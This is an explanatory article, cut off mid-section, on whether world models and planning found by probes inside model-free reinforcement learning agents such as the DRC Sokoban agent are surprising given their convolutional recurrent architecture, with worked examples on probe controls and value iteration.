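# Whether Emergent World Models in Reinforcement Learning Agents Are Surprising Given Their Architectures

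## World models, planning and the agents studied

A world model is an internal representation of an environment's state, of how actions change that state, or of both. Engineers often build one into an artificial agent so that it can test moves before making them. Other agents have no such component and learn from reward alone, yet researchers who have examined their networks report finding maps, plans or rules of motion. Some regard this as a discovery about learning, while others argue that the design of the network, or the task, made it likely from the start. Much of the most relevant work concerns a single kind of network playing the box-pushing puzzle game Sokoban, and the dispute depends on details of both the network and the game.

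### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each time step an agent (here a neural network) receives an observation of its environment, takes an action, and gets back a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations so far into a probability for each available action. Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

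Gₜ = Rₜ + γRₜ₊₁ + γ²Rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ determines how much less a reward counts the later it arrives. The Sokoban agents described below use γ = 0.97, so a reward fifty steps away counts for about a fifth as much as an immediate one. The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from it under its current policy.

These agents learn by an actor-critic method, which Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, set out for the Sokoban case. The network has two outputs, a policy (the actor) and an estimate of value (the critic). After a stretch of play, training compares the return with the critic's estimate v and moves the policy's weights in the direction

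(Gₜ − vₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ)

where π(aₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action taken. If things went better than the critic expected, the action becomes more likely; if worse, less likely. The critic does make a prediction, but it predicts one number, the return. Nothing in the procedure compares a predicted board with the board that actually followed. Whatever the network comes to hold about the effects of actions gets there because it helped to earn reward.

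### Agents with a model and agents without

Model-based agents have a component built to predict. Classically, this model has two parts: a transition model, which gives the next state for a state and an action, and a part that gives the reward. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presents a standard modern example, MuZero, which has three learned functions. A representation function turns past observations into a hidden state. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a candidate action and returns a reward and a new hidden state. A prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value. Before each move, a tree search runs the dynamics function forward along many hypothetical lines of play, with 800 simulations per move in the board games, and the agent picks its move from the result.

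MuZero is trained to predict policies, values and rewards, but its hidden state does not have to match the true state of the game. So even here, the engineers built in a component for the model and a procedure for searching with it, and training shaped the hidden state to support those predictions.

Model-free agents estimate a policy or a value directly from experience, with no predictive component. Some networks fall between model-based and model-free agents because they train without a model but have an architecture that copies a planning algorithm. Value Iteration Networks, for instance, have layers that mirror the steps of dynamic programming. Guez and colleagues dropped the copied structure and used only standard network components. They called it "perhaps surprising" that a purely model-free method did so well in domains that seem to need explicit planning.

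Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, arrange such agents by how much their designers built in. AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, has the rules of the game and a handwritten search. MuZero learns its model but keeps the handwritten search. Thinker also learns how to search, but still has an explicit model to search with. The agent that Guez and colleagues introduced has neither an explicit model nor an explicit search. "Model-free" describes only how someone built and trained an agent, not what its weights contain afterwards.

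### State, transitions and plans

The phrase "world model" covers several capacities that an agent can have separately, so evidence for one does not establish the others. A Sokoban agent might represent the present state, meaning its own position and those of the walls, boxes and targets. It might also represent what actions do, for example that stepping right into a box moves the box one square right unless something blocks it. And it might use such knowledge to plan. A network can represent the board well without having a rule for how it changes. Even a network that has the rule might use it only to recognise hopeless positions, not to compare courses of action. An agent might even play competently by relying on many rules of thumb, with very little of any of these capacities.

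Planning needs a definition before anyone can look for it in a model-free agent. The usual one in reinforcement learning has the agent consult an explicit world model and choose the action with the best predicted consequences, which rules out model-free agents by fiat. Bush and colleagues loosen it. What they are after is decision-time planning, planning that happens while the agent is choosing a move, as opposed to the use of a model during training to improve the policy. On their account an agent plans in this sense if it

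1. forms plans, that is, sequences of possible future actions;
2. evaluates those plans by predicting their consequences; and
3. is influenced by the plans when it acts.

How the agent predicts the consequences does not matter, so long as it does.

Guez and colleagues had judged planning by behaviour rather than inner workings, testing whether the agent generalises across an enormous number of layouts, learns from little data, and does better with extra time to compute. An agent could in principle pass all of those tests by some other mechanism, so Bush and colleagues examined the inside of the network. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, also distinguish having a plan from searching for one. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several whole or partial plans, evaluating their predicted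 outcomes, and selecting the plan with the highest value.

The second condition, predicting where a candidate course of action leads, is the hardest of the three to meet. A network could meet the other two by settling on a habitual route and following it, without evaluating where it leads. To make the prediction, the network must contain something that functions as a transition model, at least for the relevant part of the board. Planning as Bush and colleagues define it therefore requires a world model, but an agent can have a world model without planning.

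### Sokoban

Sokoban is a grid puzzle in which the agent moves up, down, left or right around walls and must get every box onto a target. If the agent steps into a square that holds a box, the box moves one square in the same direction. If a wall or another box is in the way, neither the agent nor the box moves. The agent cannot pull boxes. Most of this research uses a version with an eight-by-eight playable area, four boxes and four targets, and episodes of at most about 120 steps. The agent gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing one off, and gets 10 for finishing the level. In the setups of Guez and of Bush, it also loses 0.01 for every step.

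The agent can push boxes but not pull them, so some mistakes are permanent. A box pushed into a corner stays there because the agent can't get behind it. Less obvious traps are more informative, and Bush and colleagues built a set of levels around one of them. A box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, with a second box and target at the far end. The agent starts one square away from the first box. Pushing that box straight onto its target earns a point immediately but blocks the corridor, so the agent can never reach the second box and loses the completion bonus. The right move is to push the first box out of the way, go down the corridor to the second box, and return to the first later. An agent that only pursues the nearest reward fails these levels every time, and it can't learn from its mistake within a level because the level can no longer be completed.

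Sokoban is a popular test of planning. Joseph Culberson showed in 1997 that it is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that can be solved with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the puzzle. This result concerns boards of any size, and an eight-by-eight board with four boxes is much easier. Agents are unlikely to succeed by memorising solutions, because Guez and colleagues generated 900,000 training levels by program and kept separate levels for testing. They also made a medium and a hard set by removing levels that earlier versions of their own agent could solve within ten attempts, so "hard" in this literature means hard for that family of agents.

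A Sokoban agent sees the whole board at every step, and in some versions the input shows the contents of each square so directly that the agent doesn't have to work out where the boxes are. Bush and colleagues give their agent an 8 × 8 × 7 array that marks which of seven things each square contains (a wall, a box, a box on a target, and so on). The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues uses a small image with one coloured pixel per square.

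### The DRC agent

Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. In the notation DRC(D,N), D is the number of recurrent layers and N is the number of times the network runs them per move. Most of the work on its internals uses DRC(3,3), which is small by current standards. The copy that Taufeeque and colleagues trained has 1.29 million parameters.

To choose a move, the agent first passes the observation xₜ through an encoder made of a few convolutional layers. A convolution slides a small filter across the grid and performs the same computation, with the same weights, at every position. The encoder outputs iₜ, a block of numbers with a height, a width and a depth. In the Sokoban agents, the height and width match the board and the depth is 32, so every square has its own column of 32 numbers. Each of the block's 32 height-by-width slices is called a channel.

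The encoded board then goes to the ConvLSTM layers. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent unit: it keeps a memory, the cell state, from one step to the next, and uses learned gates to control what enters and leaves it. At each update

new cell = F ⊙ old cell + I ⊙ candidate
output = O ⊙ tanh(new cell)

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and the gates F, I and O lie between 0 and 1. F sets how much of the old memory survives, I how much new material comes in, and O how much the layer passes on. In an ordinary LSTM the memory is a flat list of numbers. In a ConvLSTM it has the same three-dimensional shape as the encoded board, and convolutions compute the gates and the candidate. With filters of size 3 × 3, the update at one square depends on that square and its eight neighbours. The memory for the top left corner of the board therefore sits in the top left corner of the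 cell state, and stays there.

Running the stack of D layers once is a tick. Write s for the combined memory and output of all the layers, and f for one tick. A DRC agent performs N ticks before each move, all on the same observation and with the same weights, so that the update for a whole move is

sₜ = g(sₜ₋₁, iₜ) = f(f(… f(sₜ₋₁, iₜ) …, iₜ), iₜ)

with f applied N times. For DRC(3,3) that makes nine layers of computation in sequence per move. Since sₜ carries over to the next move, work that the network has not finished in three ticks can go on in the following three. It also means that an experimenter can give a trained agent more computation without changing it, simply by making it stand still for a few steps at the start. This is the "thinking time" of the literature, and DRC agents solve more levels when they have it.

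Three shortcuts help information move through the network. The encoded observation feeds into every layer, not only the first, and the output of the last layer feeds back into the first layer at the next tick. The third shortcut, pool-and-inject, carries information across the board faster than the 3 × 3 filters can. Through the filters alone, a signal advances one square per layer, or three squares per tick in a three-layer network, but a box on one side of the board may affect a decision on the other. With pool-and-inject, each layer takes the average and the maximum of every channel over the whole board, passes them through a learned linear transformation, and adds the result to its own inputs at every square at the next tick. When Guez and colleagues removed this shortcut, the agent learned more slowly at first but ended at the same level of play, so the shortcut seems useful but not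 necessary.

After the last tick, the network flattens the final layer's output and the encoded observation into a single vector, which a fully connected layer turns into the policy and the value estimate. The DRC has a memory laid out like the board, and it can repeatedly update that memory by passing information between neighbouring positions. No part of it is trained to predict the next board or designed specifically to try out moves.

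### Probes and interventions

Researchers mainly use two techniques to look inside these networks. The first is the linear probe. As a network processes an input, its units produce numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers to predict some property. For each possible answer k, it learns a vector wₖ and computes the score wₖ · z from the activations z, then picks the answer with the highest score. Bush and colleagues used probes to predict, for each square on the board, whether the agent would later push a box off it and, if so, in which direction. There are five possible answers (up, down, left, right, never), and the probe uses only the 32 activations at that square, so it has 160 parameters. Researchers keep probes small because a large one might compute the answer itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network. For the same reason,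 they compare the result with that of a probe trained on the raw observation, or on activations from a network with the same architecture but random weights. The latter, called an untrained-network control, indicates how well the property can be predicted from the architecture's activations before any learning.

A successful probe does not show whether the network uses the information the probe found. Researchers test this by changing the activations and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted. Bush and colleagues add a probe's vector wₖ to the memory at chosen squares. For example, they add the vector for "never" along the short route to a target and see whether the agent takes the longer route. As a control, they add random vectors of similar size. Taufeeque and colleagues, in the 2024 study, instead make the smallest change that raises the probe's score to a set level. In both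 cases, an edit that is too weak has no effect, while one that is too strong puts the network in a condition it never met in training, where odd behaviour means little. A successful intervention is good evidence that a representation guides action, but it does not by itself establish that the network compared that course of action with any other. The second condition for planning therefore needs a different kind of evidence.

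### Two versions of the question

It is not surprising that such an agent models the present state, at least in Sokoban, where the input supplies the board and the ConvLSTM keeps its layout. Whether a learned model of transitions is surprising is an open question. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of a trained DRC's filters encode part of such a model, which nobody put there by hand. But a filter that connects each square to its neighbours is well suited to representing a rule about boxes that move one square at a time. In *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a plain-language summary of the probing work, Bush credits the ConvLSTM's inductive bias (its built-in lean towards some solutions over others) with encouraging an implicit model of the environment, but adds that this is "not a true world model" because it does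 not approximate the full dynamics.

It is harder to say whether the agent's use of its world model to plan is surprising, and the facts are disputed. Bush and colleagues conclude that the DRC does plan. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) agree that it forms a plan and acts on it, but report, with low confidence, that it does not search among rival plans for the one with the highest value. A memory laid out like the board and a few spare ticks of computation make planning possible, but they don't guarantee that a network will use those ticks to extend routes and abandon bad ones. Someone could therefore consistently find the agent's knowledge of the transition rules unremarkable but still find its planning remarkable.

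## What would make a world model emergent rather than expected

A probe may find a map of the board inside a Sokoban agent even though training did not put it there. The input might already have been that map, or the network's architecture might have carried it through. To tell such cases from real learning, researchers need a definition of "world model" that a network can fail to meet. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) offer one in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, having seen heated arguments about world models in which it was unclear what the two sides disagreed about.

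### The definition

The definition involves a world W, the network's input X, its activations Z at some intermediate stage, its output Y, and a model M. An observation function α turns a state of the world into an input. The first part of the network, f₁, turns that input into activations, and the second part, f₂, turns the activations into an output:

W —α→ X —f₁→ Z —f₂→ Y

M sits below this line, with two arrows leading into it. One arrow, φ, comes straight from the world and gives a simplified description of it. The other, g, comes from the activations and plays the part of a probe. The network contains the world model M if both routes from the world to M arrive at the same place:

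g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w) for every state w of the world

In their example of a robot vacuum cleaner, W is a real living room, X is what the robot's camera records, Y is the commands to its motors, and M is the robot's position on a floor plan. For a Sokoban agent, w is the position on the board, α(w) is the array that encodes it, Z is the ConvLSTM's memory after the last tick, and Y is the policy and the value estimate. M could be a list of the squares that hold boxes.

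The definition would be empty if g and φ could be any functions, because one could then choose any g and declare its output to be the model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore fix in advance which functions count as simple. These might be linear functions, single neurons or very small networks for g, and descriptions that a person can understand for φ. The equation only needs to hold approximately, so a network can satisfy the definition even if part of its competence comes from rules of thumb.

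You can't tell from a network's behaviour alone whether it meets the definition. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg see little use in saying that such a program has a model of the game.

This definition covers only states and leaves the effects of actions to later work. One could extend it with a rule T that takes a model state and an action to the next model state, and require T(φ(w), a) = φ(w′), where w′ is the state that follows w after action a. But a network that sees the whole board at every step can satisfy this equation without predicting anything. It can compute its model state afresh from each observation, and successive model states will follow the rules of Sokoban because the game does. Evidence for a transition model therefore has to come from activations that correctly represent the next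 state before the network observes it.

### Models already present in the input

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add three conditions to rule out trivial cases. They call a world model *learned* only if no equally simple function recovers M directly from the input X. For example, if g is linear, it must be impossible to recover M from X with a linear function.

The condition is harder to meet than it looks, as an example from dynamical systems theory shows. A pendulum's full state is two numbers, its angle and its speed. If someone records only the angle at regular intervals and trains a network to predict the next reading, the network's activations may form a smooth one-to-one copy of the full state space. Although the network seems to have discovered a hidden variable, the copy was already in the data. By a theorem that Floris Takens published in 1980, windows of 2n + 1 successive readings form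 such a copy for nearly any smooth system with an n-dimensional state. For the pendulum, that means five readings. The copy in the data may be bent, however, so that no linear function recovers the speed from it. If the network straightened the copy, that would count toward meeting the condition.

In Sokoban, a map of the current board does not count as emergent, because the input array already marks every box. A map of the squares where the agent will push boxes later is a better candidate.

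### Models that the output requires

They call a world model M *emergent* if no simple function recovers M from the output. A network trained to rate the sentiment of a text will represent sentiment somewhere before its last layer, so finding that representation is unsurprising. It is also unsurprising if a probe finds an agent's next move just before the policy output. A representation of the direction in which the agent will push a box twenty moves later would be emergent, since the policy covers only the next move.

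In machine learning, "emergent" often means that a property appears suddenly during training. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg distinguish their sense of the word from this one, and theirs doesn't depend on how quickly the property appears. A sentiment classifier could suddenly learn to represent sentiment without that representation being emergent in their sense, and an emergent map could form gradually over a million games.

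For reinforcement learning agents, "emergent" should also exclude whatever the training objective supplies. Engineers sometimes train an agent to predict its next observation as a side task, then discard that output after training. Finding a predictive model inside such an agent would not be surprising, even though the finished agent no longer outputs predictions. A separate question is whether earning reward in a hard enough task forces a network to contain a model. The classic argument that it does is Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970.

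### Models that the network uses

The third condition is that M be *causal*, meaning that it affects the output. Activations might contain a perfect map in one half of Z while f₂ depends only on the other half. When Z has many dimensions, some linear function will probably match a simple fact about the world that the network never uses. The strict version of the condition requires M to determine the output completely, while the weaker version requires it to determine only some aspect of the output.

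Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, ran a test of this kind on Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict legal moves when given only lists of earlier moves, never the board. They trained probes to predict the contents of each square from the network's activations, then adjusted those activations until a probe's output changed, say, from a white disc to a black one. The network's predictions shifted to match the moves that were legal on the edited board. They had to repeat the edit at several layers, because later layers drew on unedited information and partly undid the change.

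A causal result can show that a network uses a world model, but not how the model arose, because an agent can rely just as heavily on a model built into its architecture as on one that emerged during training.

### The missing condition

None of the three conditions mentions architecture. The nearest thing is a technical remark that comparing linear probes on Z and X is unfair if Z contains many more numbers than X, because the probe on Z then has more adjustable weights. To correct for this, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest passing the input through a random "control function" from X to Z and checking whether a probe can recover M from the result.

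They credit the idea to Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, although that paper's main proposal was to randomise the labels. In its control task, every word in the vocabulary gets an arbitrary part of speech, so a probe can learn the task only by memorising each word's label. A linear probe on the language model ELMo scored 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the arbitrary ones. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. The second probe was slightly more accurate on real parts of speech, but it could have memorised most of its answers. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity, and prefer probes with high selectivity.

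The term "control function" comes from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. A control function alters the representation and leaves the labels unchanged. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, showed that this is equivalent to shuffling the labels for choosing a probe, provided that the randomisation is perfect. A perfectly randomised representation contains no information about the label, but an untrained network still passes on much of its input, which is the reason to examine one when asking about architecture. Shuffling the labels therefore cannot replace testing an untrained network.

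The missing condition is that no equally simple function recovers M from f₀(x), where f₀ is the first part of the same network with random weights. A world model that fails this condition doesn't go beyond what the architecture supplies at the start. The random function has to share the architecture because a ConvLSTM with random weights keeps each square's information at or near that square, whereas a random function that mixes all the squares together would scramble the board.

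For example, suppose a probe for some property scores 0.30 on the raw input, 0.60 on the untrained network, and 0.80 on the trained network. Of the total gain of 0.50 over the raw input, 0.30 was present before training, and learning accounts for the other 0.20.

Real results fall on both sides of this example. For Othello-GPT, always guessing that a square is empty gives an error rate of 47 per cent. Small nonlinear probes on the seventh layer had an error rate of 26.2 per cent with random weights and 1.7 per cent after training on 20 million synthetic games, so training accounted for most of the improvement over guessing. Linear probes improved much less with training, from 28.7 per cent to 22.2 per cent. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports that probes on a trained molecule-building network predicted drug-likeness with a score of 0.586. Probes on the same network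 with random weights scored 0.581, so the result is not evidence that the network gained chemical knowledge from training.

Comparing against one untrained network is not enough. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of networks for brain recordings, found that scores from two random versions of the same network differed by 0.030 on average and by 0.115 in the worst case. Variation that large could account for much of the invented 0.20.

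The control can also miss real learning. Hewitt and Liang ran an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word embeddings, and a linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.3 per cent on it, against 96.6 on ELMo's trained second layer. Training barely changed accuracy, but selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer. The probe relied less on recognising individual words when it used the trained layer, which gave it less opportunity to do so.

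Pimentel and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty. Processing can't create information, so activations can't contain more about a label than the input they came from, and a large enough probe could in principle compute the label from the input alone. They conclude that one should always use the best-performing probe, however complex, and that probing for linguistic properties may not be well grounded. The difficulty is less serious here, because the question is whether training made information from a fully visible board easier to extract, and only a restricted probe can measure that.

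### What an architecture makes easy to learn

Besides what it provides before learning, an architecture has an inductive bias that influences what the network learns, and testing it with random weights reveals little about that bias. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) gives an idea of how much a design can contribute. It froze the internal weights of transformers, the usual architecture for language models, at random values and trained only the layers that convert symbols into numbers and back. The networks reached perfect accuracy on all four algorithmic tasks, sometimes beating fully trained recurrent networks. So in the invented example, learning accounts for 0.20, but the architecture may have made that 0.20 almost inevitable.

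Finding out requires training different architectures on the same task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this with five architectures in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, using a test called an inductive bias probe. The probe trains a network a little further on a new task and looks at how it generalises, rather than reading its activations. They label each state of a small world 0 or 1 at random, fine-tune the network on 100 labelled examples, and see what it predicts for other inputs. They repeat this with 100 different labellings. A network that has organised its inputs by state should give the same answer to two inputs that lead to the same state, and should often give different answers when the states differ. Each tendency gets a score, where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

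One of the test worlds is a line of five positions, and the input is a sequence of steps left, steps right and pauses. Each model was scored on how well it treated equal states alike. An LSTM scored 0.782 if it had first learned to predict such sequences and 0.456 if it started from random weights. For a transformer, the scores were 0.483 and 0.268. Training improved both architectures and widened the LSTM's lead. Someone who knew only the transformer's result would have underestimated how much a model could learn from the same data.

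Training did not improve the transformer's scores on Othello. Its score for treating equal boards alike was 0.708 untrained and 0.703 after it learned to predict moves, while its score for telling different boards apart fell from 0.843 to 0.624. Vafa and colleagues found that the trained networks tended to treat boards with the same legal moves as the same board. When they fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board itself, the result was often wrong but still allowed exactly the right moves. Those networks had kept roughly as much information about the board as move prediction required, which the "emergent" condition is meant to detect.

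This doesn't contradict the low error rates that Li and colleagues found in Othello-GPT. A small nonlinear probe can recover the board from activations even if the network doesn't generalise based on the board when it learns something new. The two methods measure different properties, and people often conflate them when they say a network "has a world model".

### New tasks and new rules

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. They got a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one of these laws, force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass. The same search on a predictor given the true masses and distances found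 Newton's law every time.

That experiment changes the task but not the world. Changing the world would also be informative for an agent. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) describes such a test for reinforcement learning. An agent learns a small grid with a reward of 4 at one end and 2 at the other. The experimenters then cut the larger reward to 1 and let the agent discover this while confined to the area near that end. Next, they start it in the middle of the grid. An agent that plans with a model should immediately head for the other end, even though it hasn't revisited the squares in between. A method with an explicit model and thorough planning did so and lost no training time. Sarsa, a standard model-free method, lost the equivalent of about 15,000 training steps. A method with the same kind of model but weak planning lost about 1,700, so the test measures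 the model and the planner together.

Their definition allows a change in the rules of motion, but the experiment changed only a reward. Success would also not by itself show that an agent had learned a world model, because *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) points out that other techniques, such as better representations, can also reduce the retraining an agent needs. An equivalent test for a DRC agent might let boxes slide two squares, retrain the agent briefly on a few levels, and check whether its plans change on others. Failure without any retraining would be little evidence against a world model, because the rules never varied while the agent was learning and it had no reason to learn to check them.

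### Surprise as probability

A finding is surprising to the extent that it was improbable given what people already knew about the architecture, task and training. Information theory measures surprise in bits as log₂(1/p), where p is the prior probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an informed observer gives a network with a board-shaped memory a 0.7 probability of learning a map of future box movements, and a network without one a 0.1 probability. Finding the map would carry about 0.5 bits of surprise in the first network and about 3.3 bits in the second.

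Much of the dispute about emergent world models is over these priors, which are hard to recover in hindsight because a neat mechanism, once published, can easily seem like something the architecture obviously favoured. The estimate also depends on the description of the finding. "Some trace of a plan" is far more probable than "a plan built by extending routes from boxes and targets", so a sceptic who gives the first description isn't disagreeing with an enthusiast who gives the second. A fair comparison requires settling the description and its probability before examining the network.

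How surprising a finding is doesn't determine how important it is. If engineers can steer an agent by editing its plan, that matters to anyone who wants to control the agent, even if the plan was predictable. A quirk in one network may be very surprising but unimportant.

Surprise is also different from confidence that a finding is real, though the prior affects both. Suppose an experiment produces a result that is ten times as likely if the map exists as if it doesn't. With a prior of 0.7, the probability that the map exists rises to 0.96. With a prior of 0.1, it rises only to about 0.53. The more surprising a map would be, the more evidence is needed to establish it. If further experiments confirm the map in both cases, confidence approaches certainty in both, but the second finding remains more surprising.

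### Tests that would separate the two views

1. **Input control.** Train the same kind of probe on the raw input. For a recurrent agent this should include a window of recent inputs, since several frames together may contain what one frame lacks. If the probe does as well there as on the activations, there is no gain for learning to explain.

2. **Output control.** Try to recover the property from the policy and the value estimate, and check whether any term in the training objective rewards predicting it. Success on either count makes the representation expected.

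3. **Untrained network.** Run the probe on several copies of the architecture with different random weights, and report the spread. Only a gain well outside that spread counts as learned.

4. **Architecture contrast.** Train networks with and without a map-like memory on the same levels until they play equally well, then look for the same property in each. If it appears only in the first kind, that favours the explanation from design. If it appears in both, the task or the training method becomes the likelier cause. Unequal skill would spoil the comparison, because a weak agent may lack a plan simply because it is weak.

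5. **Time course in training.** Probe the network at many points during training. A property that the architecture supplies is there at step zero. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, did this for human chess concepts at every block of AlphaZero's network. Many of the concepts appeared at about the same early point, just as the network's choice of moves was changing rapidly, and a second training run went much the same way. Such consistency suggests that the outcome was probable given the design and the task, even if nobody had predicted it.

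6. **Intervention.** Edit the representation to confirm that the agent acts on it.

7. **Adaptation to changed rules.** Alter one rule, allow a little retraining in a few situations, and test the agent in others. Vafa and colleagues' method does something similar for new tasks in an unchanged world. Quick and general adjustment favours a reusable transition model over a collection of habits, provided that a control agent with equally good representations but no such model adjusts more slowly.

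## The argument from architecture

The case for finding the DRC's world model unremarkable has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Sokoban changes by local rules on a grid.
2. A ConvLSTM applies the same local computation at every square, over and over, and keeps a memory for each square.
3. A network of that kind can compute plans on a grid.
4. So training will probably find such a computation.

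The description of the game is nearly right. When the agent tries to push a box, the two move only if the square beyond the box is free, so Sokoban's rule extends two squares from the agent in a straight line. Information in a three-layer DRC can travel three squares in a tick, far enough to cover everything that determines whether a push succeeds.

Other facts about the game depend on the whole board. To push a box left, the agent has to be able to reach the box's right side, and a distant wall may prevent that. A network can still compute whether a path exists by repeating a local step. It marks the agent's square, then repeatedly marks every free square next to a marked one until there are none left to mark. The argument therefore depends on repetition as well as local filters.

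Two parts of the network, pool-and-inject and the final fully connected layer, aren't local. A convolution treats a square at the edge like one in the middle, so Guez and colleagues added a channel with ones along the boundary and zeros inside.

### Planning as a convolution

That a convolutional network can plan on a grid is something Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, showed by construction. They started from value iteration, a classical planning algorithm. It begins with a guess at the value of every state, usually zero, and improves all the guesses together:

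Qₙ(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Vₙ(s′)
Vₙ₊₁(s) = maxₐ Qₙ(s, a)

Here R is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and P(s′ | s, a) is the transition model, which gives the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. Q is the value of taking a particular action and then acting as well as possible. With enough repetitions, V settles at the best achievable value, and the best action in each state is the one with the highest Q.

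If the states are the squares of a grid, as they are when an agent only has to walk to a goal, every part of the update has a counterpart in a convolutional network:

| Value iteration | Network |
| --- | --- |
| Values Vₙ | One channel, with one number per square |
| Reward R | A "reward image" that convolutional layers compute from the observation |
| Discounted transitions γP | The weights of a 3 × 3 filter, one filter per action |
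| Sum over next states s′ | The convolution |
| Q for one action | One output channel |
| Maximum over actions | Maximum over the channels at each square |
| Next repetition | The same layers again, with the same weights |

A 3 × 3 filter is large enough because one step takes the agent only to an adjacent square. Tamar and colleagues set the number of repetitions in proportion to the size of the grid, so that information from the goal could reach every square. Their reinforcement learning experiments used 10 repetitions for 8 × 8 maps and 20 for 16 × 16 maps. The Q values at the agent's own square then go to an ordinary policy layer. Training adjusts the filters and the reward image together, and nobody has to supply the true rules.

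A corridor of five squares is small enough to work through by hand. The agent can step left or right. Reaching square 5 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The filter for "right" has a weight of 0.9 on the right-hand neighbour and zeros elsewhere, and the filter for "left" is its mirror image. The reward image contains a 1 for stepping right from square 4 and zeros otherwise. All values start at 0, and square 5 stays at 0 because the episode ends there.

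At the first update, stepping right from square 4 is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, and no other step is worth anything. At the second, stepping right from square 3 is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The value spreads backwards from the goal, one square per update:

| After update | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
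| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

A fifth update does not change the values. An agent in square 3 compares 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for going right with 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 for going left, so it goes right. An agent in square 1 has no reason to prefer either direction until the fourth update.

The transition model in this example is just the position of one weight. The 0.9 is on the right side of the filter because stepping right moves the agent one square to the right.

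If square 3 contains a wall, the network still computes as if the agent could pass through it, because the filter is the same everywhere. *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) notes this limitation of convolutions, which force the transition probabilities to be the same at every position. The network can compensate by adding a penalty for entering square 3 to the reward image. Without a penalty, that step would be worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to an agent in square 2. A penalty of 1 lowers the value to −0.19, so the agent stays away, but a penalty of 0.5 lowers it only to 0.31, so the agent still walks into the wall.

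Tamar and colleagues found that their trained networks had learned this remedy. The reward image was strongly negative at obstacles, positive at the goal and slightly negative elsewhere. The networks planned good routes even though their transition model was wrong about walls, so successful planning is weak evidence that an agent's transition model is accurate.

ConvLSTMs are closely related to value iteration networks. *Gated Path Planning Networks* (2018) rewrote the value iteration update as a recurrent convolutional network, which updates each square's state by applying a convolution to the patch around it and then taking a maximum. It then replaced that update with the gated update of an LSTM, on the grounds that recurrent networks without gates are hard to train. The resulting LSTM keeps a memory for each square and takes its inputs from neighbouring squares, which makes it nearly the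 same as one layer of a DRC.

### Where Sokoban does not fit

In the corridor, a state is the agent's position, so one number per square covers every state. In Sokoban, a state also includes the positions of all four boxes. An empty eight-by-eight board has 635,376 arrangements of four identical boxes, each leaving 60 squares for the agent, which makes about 38 million states. Walls reduce the number but leave it large. The cell states of a DRC(3,3) contain only 8 × 8 × 32 × 3 = 6,144 numbers. The network can't keep a separate value for every state, so it can't run exact value iteration on the whole game the way a value iteration network does on a maze.

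Planning for a single box is much easier because the state consists only of the box's square and which side of it the agent is on. There are at most 64 × 4 = 256 such states, and four channels are enough to store a value for each. A DRC could therefore plan routes for single boxes by local updates, provided it also computed which sides of the box the agent could reach. It would need an additional mechanism for boxes that obstruct each other, as in the levels where the nearest box blocks the corridor to the next one.

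The claim that local updates can compute plans holds exactly for walking through a maze but only approximately for Sokoban. In Guez and colleagues' tests, an adapted value iteration network performed far worse than the DRC on Sokoban, even though it had a built-in planning loop. Resemblance to value iteration alone therefore does not explain why the DRC was good at the game.

### How far information travels in one move

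A local computation also needs enough repetitions. At one square per layer, diagonals included, a signal in DRC(3,3) can travel

3 layers × 3 ticks × 1 square = 9 squares per move

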